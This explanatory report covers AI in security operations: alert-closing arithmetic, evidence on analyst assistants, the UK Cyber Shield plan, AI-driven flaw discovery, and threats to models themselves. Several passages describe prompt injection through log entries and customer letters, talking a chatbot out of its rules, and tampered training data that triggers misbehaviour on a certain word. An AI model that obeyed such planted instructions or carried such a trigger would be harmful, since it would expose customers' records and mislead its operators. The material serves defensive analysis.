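Because attacks are rare, most alerts in a security operations centre (SOC) are false, even when the detector is good. AI can help a person handle each alert faster, or it can close alerts and block attacks without waiting for a person. Most published trials measure how much time people save. Letting AI act alone saves far more time, but its mistakes are more dangerous because nobody sees them until later.

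### From alert to closed case

Suppose the insurer's login model flags a login to a claims handler's account from a new country at three in the morning. The analyst on duty first checks whether the claims handler is travelling, whether she has used this device before, and what the account opened after the login. This information is in several systems, so collecting it can take longer than judging it. A language model can turn a plain-language question into a database query or explain an obscure command. An agent can run the queries itself and return a timeline.

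The main danger at this step is treating missing data as evidence that nothing happened. For example, if the mail server has stopped sending its logs, a search for suspicious mail activity will find nothing, and the agent may report that there was none. Its summary should list the sources it searched and any that returned no data.

The analyst then judges whether the login was harmless. A model can propose a verdict and give reasons, but wrong reasons can still sound convincing, so each reason should link to the log entry it is based on. Some of those entries contain text that the attacker wrote and can use to hijack a triage agent.

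If the case looks serious or unclear, the analyst escalates it to a senior colleague or to whoever owns the affected system, and a model can write the summary for them. An agent can also ask the claims handler whether the login was hers, though not by email, because a thief who controls her account could reply.

Containment means stopping an attack from going further, for example by ending the session, resetting the password or isolating the laptop (cutting it off from the network). A model can recommend these actions, and an agent with the right permissions can carry them out. Taking one of these actions by mistake immediately interrupts somebody's work.

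Finally, the analyst records the evidence and the verdict and closes the case. A model can draft the record, but if the detector retrains on past verdicts, as Google's does, a person needs to check each record before its verdict enters the training data. Otherwise, if the AI closes a real attack as harmless, the detector learns to ignore the next attack of the same kind.

### The arithmetic of closing alerts automatically

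The detector in the worked example raises about 10,100 alerts a day, of which 99 are real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 840 analyst-hours, or the full shifts of 105 people. If an AI system reads every alert first and closes 90% of the false ones, but also 2% of the real ones, about 1,000 false alerts and 97 real ones remain. Analysts can review these in about 90 hours, but they never see the roughly two real attacks a day that the AI closed.

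With *F* for the number of false alerts, *T* for the number of real ones, *c* for the share of false alerts that the AI closes, *m* for the share of real ones that it wrongly closes, and *t* for the hours a person spends on each alert, the general formula is:

hours left = *t* × (*F* × (1 − *c*) + *T* × (1 − *m*))

The number of attacks closed unseen is *T* × *m*. Closing more false alerts usually means closing more real ones too, because some attacks look much like ordinary work. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented pairs of rates, and a real team would have to measure its own.

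| False alerts closed | Real alerts wrongly closed | Analyst-hours left per day | Attacks closed unseen per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 842 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 175 | 1 every two days |
| 90% | 2% | 91 | 2 |
| 95% | 5% | 50 | 5 |
| 99% | 15% | 15 | 15 |

Few organisations have the 105 analysts on shift that they would need to read every alert. Ten analysts have 80 hours between them, enough to read 960 alerts. If they pick at random from the full queue, they will find about nine of the 99 attacks and leave 90 unread. If the AI closes alerts first, it will miss two attacks a day, but the same ten analysts can read most of the remaining alerts and find about 85. This assumes that the analysts never make mistakes, but the difference is so large that the assumption hardly matters. A team that can already read every alert would miss two attacks a day by using the AI this way and find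 no extra ones in return.

The loss may also be smaller than it looks, because an attack often raises several alerts and the team needs to see only one of them. But the same model reads all of them, and whatever causes it to misjudge one is likely to cause it to misjudge the others. Multiplying the error rates, which gives an eight-in-a-million chance of missing an attack with three alerts, would therefore understate the risk.

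### Setting and auditing a closing rule

A closing rule states which alerts the AI may close without a person reviewing them. The team should decide how many real attacks it is willing to miss this way before it works out how much work the rule can save within that limit. A team that starts from the hours saved tends to set the limit higher, because it sees the savings every day but can easily overlook the missed attacks.

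Some alerts should be exempt from the rule, however confident the AI is. The insurer might exempt alerts about administrators' accounts, the backup servers and the system that pays claims. There are few of these alerts, so exempting them adds little time, and a missed attack on one of these targets could do the most harm.

Before the rule takes effect, the AI should run alongside the analysts for a few weeks, recording which alerts it would have closed while they handle as many as they can. The analysts should not see its verdicts, or the comparison will partly measure how much they trust it. This trial gives a good estimate of *c*, since false alerts are plentiful, but a poor one of *m*, because most organisations see few real attacks.

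Staged attacks can fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that the AI closes no more than 2% of real attacks, a team needs to stage 150 attacks and have the AI close none of them. This follows from the rule that when no errors occur in *n* trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The staged attacks should be as varied as possible, since the team learns little more from ten repeats of one technique than from a single try. Even then, the result holds only for attacks like the staged ones.

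Once the rule is live, analysts can audit it by rereading a random sample of closed alerts, but this is better at detecting a collapse in the AI's accuracy than at finding rare mistakes. In the worked example, the AI closes about 9,000 false alerts and two real ones a day, so only one closure in 4,500 is wrong. An analyst who rereads 100 closures a day, which takes a full shift, will find a missed attack about once every 45 days. If a new kind of attack led the AI to close 200 real alerts a day, the same analyst would find about two of them on the first day.

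Most of the audit time is better spent rereading closures where the AI was least confident or where an error would do the most damage, with a small random sample as a check on everything else. The team should also keep staging attacks. Whenever it discovers an attack another way, such as through a call from the bank, it should search the closed alerts for earlier signs of it. All this depends on keeping closed alerts and their evidence long enough. The team should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

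### Evidence on speed and accuracy

The best-known controlled trials are Microsoft's tests of its own product, Security Copilot, a language-model assistant that answers analysts' questions and drafts text for them. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes how people from outside the company worked in a copy of Microsoft's security software set up for the experiment. Half of them had access to Copilot, and everyone did the same four tasks: summarising an incident, analysing a script, writing an incident report and choosing how to respond.

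Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that analysts new to the career were 26% faster and gave 44% more accurate answers with Copilot than those without it. The 73% in the headline applies only to questions about the right remedy. Accuracy on incident reports improved by 11%. Microsoft also tested 147 security professionals, who were 22% faster with the tool but only 7% more accurate, according to its report *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*. Presumably they already knew most of the information it could provide.

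Bono and Xu later ran a similar trial with IT administrators, the people who manage accounts and devices. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), they report 35% better accuracy and 30% less time across tasks involving sign-in problems, device policies and faulty devices. Sorting out a failed sign-in is close to what an analyst does with a login alert, but the other two kinds of task have little to do with attacks. In live SOCs, adopting such tools was also associated with a fall of about 30% in the time taken to resolve incidents. Those organisations chose whether to adopt the tools, so the better-run ones may simply have adopted them first.

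Random assignment makes the trials fairly convincing about the tasks they cover. But Microsoft built the product, paid for the trials and chose the tasks, and the models behind Copilot in 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than current ones. The tasks also start after somebody has decided that an incident deserves attention, so the trials measure how well Copilot helps people understand and report an attack. They don't measure how often an analyst using Copilot would dismiss a real one.

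In the worked example, a 26% saving cuts 840 hours to about 620. That is a large saving, but it leaves ten analysts almost as far behind as before. Only closing alerts unread brings the queue down to a size they can handle, and the Copilot trials did not test that.

There is less evidence from outside Microsoft. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked with the security company eSentire on *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), which examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model during ten months of ordinary work. The analysts mostly asked the model to explain commands and other technical data or to improve their writing, in exchanges of one to three turns. They generally made the final judgement themselves. The study had no control group and did not measure accuracy, but it shows what analysts choose to delegate when nobody has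 set them a task.

*Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a controlled comparison by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 148 analysts investigated simulated alerts with or without an AI agent. Those with the agent were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which makes the agent, commissioned the study, so it is not the independent evidence a buyer would want. The larger gains are still plausible, since an agent gathers context without waiting for questions, unlike an assistant.

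### When analysts stop checking

All these results are averages over cases in which the tool was mostly right, so they do not show what people do when it is wrong. Research in other fields gives reason to worry. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Trained analysts may do better than students, but they work long shifts and read hundreds of similar alerts.

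A human check adds safety only if the person sometimes disagrees with the tool for good reason. Suppose the AI's verdicts are right 95% of the time and an analyst approves all of them. The final decisions are still right 95% of the time, and the organisation has paid for a review that changed nothing. It may even be worse off than if it had openly automated the decisions, because managers believe that somebody is checking them.

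The team can measure this by occasionally slipping in cases where the AI's summary is deliberately wrong and counting how many the analysts correct. The rate at which analysts overrule the tool is less informative by itself, because a rate near zero might mean that the tool is excellent or that analysts accept its summaries without checking them. Showing the evidence before the verdict also helps, as does having analysts write down their own view before seeing the AI's in a small share of cases.

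Over-reliance on AI can also erode a team's skills over time. Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by working through dull alerts, which are the ones AI takes over first. If a team automates all of them, in a few years it may have nobody who can audit the rule for closing alerts.

### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that attackers' use of agents does not mean defenders should automate just as freely. His article, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. Heaton (2026) explains in *Why AI defence will not cancel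 out AI attackers* that a defender needs a budget to replace an old server, or permission for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break.

Martin (2026) sets out the argument in three parts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. First, an attack gives a clear signal of success, such as the exploit working or the malware contacting its owner, and an automated system can keep trying until that happens. Defence often has no such signal, because a quiet week after a firewall change may mean the change worked or nobody attacked.

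Second, defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can take down the company's remote access, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon writes that to some board members, an outage caused by a botched defence is much like one caused by an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone." Third, because mistakes can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure, a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

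The argument's strongest point is about live systems. Its point about success signals is weaker, because some defensive work has them. A team can stage an attack and see whether the alert gets through triage, or isolate a laptop and see whether the malware's traffic stops. Failure can also hurt attackers, since a clumsy attempt can reveal them.

The claim about responsibility is the most debatable. No one can weigh each of 10,000 actions a day, but a named person can approve a rule, set its limits and answer for its results, much as an engineer answers for a circuit breaker without deciding each time it trips. On that view, responsibility determines what the rules may permit and how well somebody must test them beforehand, but does not require a person to approve every action. The arrangement needs a manager who will defend the rule after it has caused an outage, and in many organisations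 such a manager may be harder to find than the technology.

### Five factors for judging automation

Martin reports that Chismon recommends starting automation with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) for human analysts. Chismon also offers five factors for judging the risk of automating a task: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Each factor can be turned into a question about a proposed action, as in this table for three common tasks.

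| Factor | Summarising a threat report | Isolating a laptop | Changing a firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does it touch? | The analysts who read the summary | One machine and its user | Everything whose traffic the rule covers |
| Impact: what does a mistake do? | Misleads a reader | Stops one person working | Can cut off a whole service |
| Criticality: how vital is what it touches? | No live system | Low for most staff, high for a few | Often high, and not always known |
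| Predictability: can anyone foresee the effect? | Mostly, and a reader can check the original | Yes | Often not, because old systems have undocumented connections |
| Reversibility: how easily can someone undo it? | Discard the summary | Reconnect it in minutes | Restore the rule quickly, but not the lost business |

Summarising a threat report is safe to automate as long as a person reads the result. If the summary instead feeds the firewall's list of blocked addresses, the task has become a firewall change and needs the stricter treatment.

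Isolating a laptop is a good candidate for automatic action, within limits. The insurer should exempt machines that must stay connected, such as the one that runs the telephone exchange, and keep open the channel staff use to reconnect isolated machines. It should also cap how many laptops the agent may isolate in an hour. Isolating one laptop disrupts little, but a rule that wrongly flags a routine software update as malware could quickly isolate every laptop in the company.

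For most firewall changes, the AI should draft the rule and a person should approve it. The draft can include a list of last month's connections that the rule would have blocked, which makes its effect more predictable. A rule that expires after an hour unless someone confirms it is easier to reverse, and helps if the change locks out the administrators. Blocking one web address known to spread malware is a much smaller change than closing a port that many programs use, so the two can follow different procedures.

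Simple arithmetic can show how sure the AI must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *a* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *w* the loss that acting now prevents if the attack is real, compared with waiting for a person. Acting at once is worthwhile when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *w*)

As a hypothetical example, if a needless isolation costs $300 in lost work and a prompt one prevents $30,000 of damage, the threshold is about 1%. If a mistaken firewall change costs $60,000 and a prompt one prevents the same damage, the threshold is 67%. Two actions against the same attack can therefore require very different levels of confidence. *w* may be large overnight when nobody is on duty, but it is small when an analyst is already watching, so there is then little reason to let the AI act first.

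The formula treats each action separately, which is misleading when there are many. In the worked example, about 9% of the alerts left after automatic closing are real, well above the 1% threshold. But isolating a laptop for every one of these alerts could cut off up to a thousand innocent employees a day. That would cost far more than a thousand times $300, because the company would stop functioning.

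Joint guidance from the NCSC and its international partners gives similar advice for agents in general. According to a summary republished by New Business, it recommends starting small, using agents only for low-risk tasks and applying established security controls from the outset. Heaton, whose consultancy advises small businesses, suggests asking a supplier what the product does on its own, what it only recommends and how to undo a wrong action. He also suggests asking which of the buyer's current problems the product would solve. An AI product will not fix late patching, for example, if the cause is that nobody will approve the downtime.

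### Cyber Shield and the case for machine speed

The strongest reason to automate more is that attacks may become too fast for people to stop. In September 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into several organisations' networks at once, with little human direction. The NCSC said in July 2026 that attackers with AI can already cut scouting and the search for weaknesses from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. If an intruder can go from a stolen password to the customer database in ten minutes, an analyst who takes five minutes to read each alert will reach the right one too late.

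Cyber Shield is the UK government's answer to this problem. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is developing it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The plan is for "red" agents to probe systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the functions it will need. The agents must be reliable enough to make significant changes to live systems, and able to explain those changes. They must cooperate securely across organisations and share what they learn, so that lessons from an attack on one hospital help protect the others. The programme also needs automated ways to find and fix flaws, scan the country's networks and block threats nationwide.

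The same agency is therefore building autonomous defence while warning organisations not to rely on it. The two positions are compatible. Chismon calls safe autonomous action an unsolved problem, and the NCSC acknowledges that some of the Shield's functions need significant research progress. The NCSC has since added an AI chapter, introduced in an October post, to its published list of research problems. This appears to be the agenda that Chismon had promised.

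As of early December 2026, Cyber Shield is a funded plan with few working parts. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, as The Record notes, but fully autonomous repair does not. In October the government committed £60 million to the Shield, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), including a £25 million challenge fund for British companies and preparatory work on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting for trying out such tools. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for vulnerabilities. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* that the announcement gives no deployment date and leaves open how much human oversight the tools will have. The omission about oversight is more serious because the programme is meant to act faster than people can.

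In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke of having the Shield in operation within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In November, the agency warned in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* that AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure would come within two years. If the warning is right and the Shield takes the full five years, hospitals and power companies will face such attacks for at least two and a half years before it is ready. This supports Chismon's advice that organisations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in".

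Critics in the security industry mostly doubt that organisations can use what the Shield would provide. Michael Adjei of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, and that public bodies may struggle to pay for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to a large-scale scanner's findings if nobody had time to act on them, which would repeat the alert queue problem on a national scale. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that the organisations attackers break into today usually have weak passwords, poor monitoring or badly configured systems, and that an AI agent would not flag many of these failures. All three work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in how the money is spent, but their points are specific and an organisation can easily check them against its own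 records.

SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) says that solutions to current problems already exist, even if many organisations have not applied them, and that the Shield is for future attacks that have no solution yet. The government launched a voluntary pledge on the basics, with 60 founding signatories, on the same day the NCSC published its plans.

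The evidence does not yet settle how urgent this is. The NCSC said in July that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks, from first entry to final damage, on real systems. Martin found that by late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. Over the same summer, however, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The attackers' speed was new, but the ordinary repairs Jepson lists would have stopped many of them.

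Faster defence also creates risks beyond the organisation that uses it. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper of July 2026, considers electricity networks, where automatic countermeasures could affect neighbouring countries or escalate a conflict if an attack is blamed on the wrong party. It calls for limits on what agents may do alone, thresholds at which a person must step in, and records that let others audit the agents' actions. An insurer that isolates laptops automatically needs the same kinds of control on a much smaller scale, and can test them this year without waiting for the national programme.

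## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Besides detecting and responding to attacks, AI can help prevent them by finding software flaws so they can be fixed before attackers use them. Language models have made finding flaws much faster and cheaper, but people still do much of the work of checking flaws, repairing them and installing the fixes, so flaws now pile up at those steps.

### From discovery to a repaired computer

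Suppose a flaw in the insurer's claims website lets a customer open a stranger's claim by changing one digit in a page's address. To protect customers, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to whoever maintains the code. A developer then writes a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw), tests that it breaks nothing else and releases a new version. Everyone who runs the old version then has to install the new one. Attackers can use the flaw until that happens, so speeding up one step protects nobody if the time saved is lost waiting for the next.

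When the insurer owns the code, all of this happens inside one company. But most websites also depend on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Whoever finds a flaw, the maintainer and the thousands of organisations that need the patch may not know one another.

AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. A model can read code, guess where a flaw might be and run the program to check. It can also write a proof of concept, a demonstration attack that makes the flaw easier to confirm, and draft and test a patch. The maintainer still has to decide whether the patch suits the rest of the program, and each user has to decide when to risk changing a live system. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the page for a commercial scanner, describes a similar division of labour, in which the model drafts a patch for each validated finding and a person must approve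 it before release.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test how much of this work programs could do without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that an earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs on an artificial computer design. This time the organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects. After three unscored practice rounds, the seven finalist teams' systems had to find the flaws, prove that they were real and patch them. The scoring favoured fast patches and penalised inaccurate work.

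According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Many accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

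DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any one success, such as a proof or a patch, as a task, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The presentation puts the teams' total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, which is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. The cost per flaw is much higher than the cost per task partly because several teams often solved the same task. It is still low compared with the rewards that companies pay for serious flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

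The contest did not test whether busy maintainers would accept the patches or hospitals would install them, and the organisers already knew where most of the flaws were. DARPA then offered another $1.4 million in prizes for work on software in actual use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws by the time this phase ended in March 2026. Other programmes were soon finding thousands of flaws.

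### The volume of flaws in 2026

Publicly known flaws usually get an entry in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that two large cataloguing operations had also been adding old flaws, which accounts for some of the increase. The forecast of 66,000 in that title, made in June, was far too low.

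Microsoft's monthly updates show the same surge. Before June, the company fixed about 100 flaws a month, according to a count by the security group Cisco Talos reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). It fixed 975 in September and more than 1,400 in October. October's total alone exceeds the total for 2020, the previous record year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the number of discoveries.

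These are released patches, so fixing can speed up too, at least where one company owns the code and pays the developers. But Microsoft's customers then have to install the updates, and they often test them first in case they interfere with other software. One update can contain many fixes, so the customers' work has probably grown less than the number of fixes.

### Glasswing and the disputed count of fixes

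Open-source maintainers have far fewer people than Microsoft. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model for finding flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results, so outsiders can follow that part of the work. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for its Claude models as of 2 November:

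| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck. It now skips that step for many findings, partly because some maintainers have asked for everything at once. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without human review and may include false positives. The firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings, but this rate is weak evidence of the quality of most reports, which were not reviewed. The confirmed findings also include real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

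VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger had 5,276 entries, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and 193 were still waiting to be sent. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes than in early September.

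KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two counts of fixes differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw that a maintainer has since patched, while VulnCheck counted only those labelled "fixed" in the ledger. About 400 of VulnCheck's 4,866 therefore probably have patches already. Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them, 12% by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's.

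Some of VulnCheck's criticism goes too far. VulnCheck treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Many of the reports are also recent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) shows that the ledger listed only 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in early September, so maintainers probably had less than two months to deal with more than half of November's list. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how the numbers look.

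### Why faster finding lengthens the list

If maintainers start with *L₀* unrepaired flaws, receive *a* reports a day and repair *r* flaws a day, then after *t* days the list has

*L* = *L₀* + (*a* − *r*) × *t*

flaws. Anthropic's own totals supply the numbers. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as quoted by Openwall (2026), which left 1,499 flaws unrepaired. By 2 November, 164 days later, it was 4,458. Reports had arrived at about 21 a day and patches at about three, so the list grew by 18 a day. At that rate of repair, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if no more reports came.

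The formula treats *a* and *r* as independent, but the same people usually check the reports and write the patches. For example, a maintainer might have 100 hours a month and need two hours to check each report and eight to fix each real flaw. The table shows what happens when this maintainer checks every report before fixing anything.

| Situation | Reports a month | Hours spent checking | Flaws fixed | Real flaws added to the list |
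|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI searching, all reports real | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Three times as many reports, all real | 30 | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| Three times as many, half of them false | 30 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| All real, and AI patches halve the fixing time | 30 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, and good proofs cut checking to half an hour | 30 | 15 | 21 | 9 |

Tripling the number of flaw reports halves the number of repairs, because checking the reports takes up time needed for fixing flaws. AI-written patches only return the number of repairs to its original level. The largest gain comes when the finder does more of the checking before sending the report.

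The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices, have had this problem. In May, curl's Daniel Stenberg spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one minor flaw, according to KIberblick. Of 34 later Anthropic reports, curl judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor, and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, in a passage reproduced by longform.social.

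KIberblick runs a small AI scanning project that checks every finding and attaches a proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The publisher reported this figure about its own project, and 15 software projects are easier to look after than 680, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for a model's work, which can produce more draft patches, but they do not directly pay maintainers to review them. By October, the software company Red Hat had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project, according to Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Cisco Talos expects discoveries to level off once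 AI has worked through old code, but somebody would still have to fix the flaws already found.

A long list of flaws helps maintainers if they can use it to fix the worst ones first, and it does not in itself make software more dangerous, because the flaws already existed. Choosing what to fix first requires accurate severity ratings, and in one comparison that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The danger is that attackers will find the same flaws before they are patched. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, expects this risk to be greatest before defenders have adapted, because both sides can use comparable tools.

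### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are published, but the number they exploit is growing with the total. VulnCheck finds that they exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and that this share has stayed steady while the total has doubled. That share comes to about 670 flaws for the 2025 total and about 1,400 for the count in mid-November.

Other counts show a smaller rise. According to Cisco Talos, additions to the list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, grew by 37% while published flaws grew by 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The three organisations count different things, so their totals do not match, but none of the counts suggests that the threat has stayed the same.

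The 1.4% figure is more useful for deciding what to patch first. From January to mid-October 2026, Microsoft fixed over 4,000 flaws, and only 26 Microsoft flaws were added to CISA's list. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs that teams should start with those 26. This is sensible, but a flaw gets onto the list only after attackers have exploited it. The insurer should also quickly patch serious flaws in anything strangers can reach from the internet, such as its claims website, and leave the rest to its normal monthly updates.

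Organisations may have little time to install a patch. The average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to an adviser at the security company Recorded Future quoted by Carrier Management (2026). Google's researchers suggest that attackers use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and find what the patch repaired. If so, releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, and anyone slow to install it may be worse off than before its release.

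Flaws found by AI have so far led to few known attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. One was in the publishing software Ghost and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which is the purpose of finding them. The flaws are not trivial as a group, since Google found that those discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*).

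### When the flawed program is an AI product

Much of an AI product is ordinary software. Suppose a scanner that uses machine learning discovers that the insurer's chatbot can fetch any customer's record because the database connection doesn't check who is asking, and a developer adds the check. This is AI for cyber defence, because the scanner found a flaw in ordinary code. The same scanner and developer could have found and fixed the same mistake in the payroll program. The repair also makes the AI system more secure, without anyone needing to understand the model.

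A scanner of this kind cannot repair flaws that the model learned in training. Even when the code has no mistakes, prompt injection can work on a chatbot, and a disguised file can get past a malware detector. A language model may also repeat private text from its training data, and a model trained on tampered data may misbehave whenever a certain word appears. These weaknesses are in the model's weights, so editing the code does not remove them. Retraining can make the bad behaviour rarer, and the software around the model can limit the damage.

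Testing a repair is also harder for the chatbot than for ordinary software. After patching the database connection, the developer can rerun the proof of concept, confirm that it fails and explain why every similar request will fail too. A chatbot retrained to refuse a malicious prompt may still obey the same request in different words. The insurer could therefore fix every flaw the scanner finds and still have a chatbot that reveals someone else's medical claim to a user who phrases the request in the right way.

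## Protecting a model from manipulated inputs and training data

Editing code cannot repair a model's weights, so defenders try to make particular attacks harder. An attacker can change an input so that a trained model misjudges it (evasion), tamper with the training data (poisoning), or put instructions in text that a language model reads (prompt injection). A defence against any of these often looks excellent until someone designs an attack specifically against it.

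### Describing the attacker

A threat model is a written description of the attacker a defence must withstand. ("Model" here does not mean a machine learning model.) It covers what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they can change, and whether they act during the AI model's training or once it is in use. Without a threat model, nobody can test a claim such as "our chatbot is secure", because the attacker is unspecified.

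NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of which is draft SP 2400-102, provides common terms for attacks on machine-learning systems. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to the summary *Adversarial Machine Learning (NIST)*, knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything including the weights, to "black-box", where they can only submit inputs and see outputs.

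The insurance company might have four threat models. The first assumes that the company also uses a model to check photos of damaged cars for signs of fraud.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | What the attacker can change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster alters a photo so that the model passes it | A wrong verdict on one claim | Verdicts on earlier photos | The photo | Use |
| Someone fills chats with misleading text that the insurer later trains on | Lasting misbehaviour | That the insurer trains on its chats | A small part of the training data | Training |
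| Someone puts an instruction in a letter that the chatbot summarises | Another customer's file | That a language model reads the letters | The letter | Use |
| A customer talks the chatbot out of its rules | A forbidden answer | Whatever trial and error reveals | Their own messages | Use |

A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing about the others. Checking the training data, for example, will not stop the letter. If the insurer is unsure what the attacker knows, it should assume they know how the defence works. Many suppliers describe their methods publicly, and an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it.

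Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the previous edition of the catalogue, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The main changes NIST announced for the draft are its focus on agents and a new index of attacks on agents, alongside the general index. The draft is also part of a new series of publications. NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December 2026, so a contract that refers to the catalogue should name the edition.

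### How small changes add up to evasion

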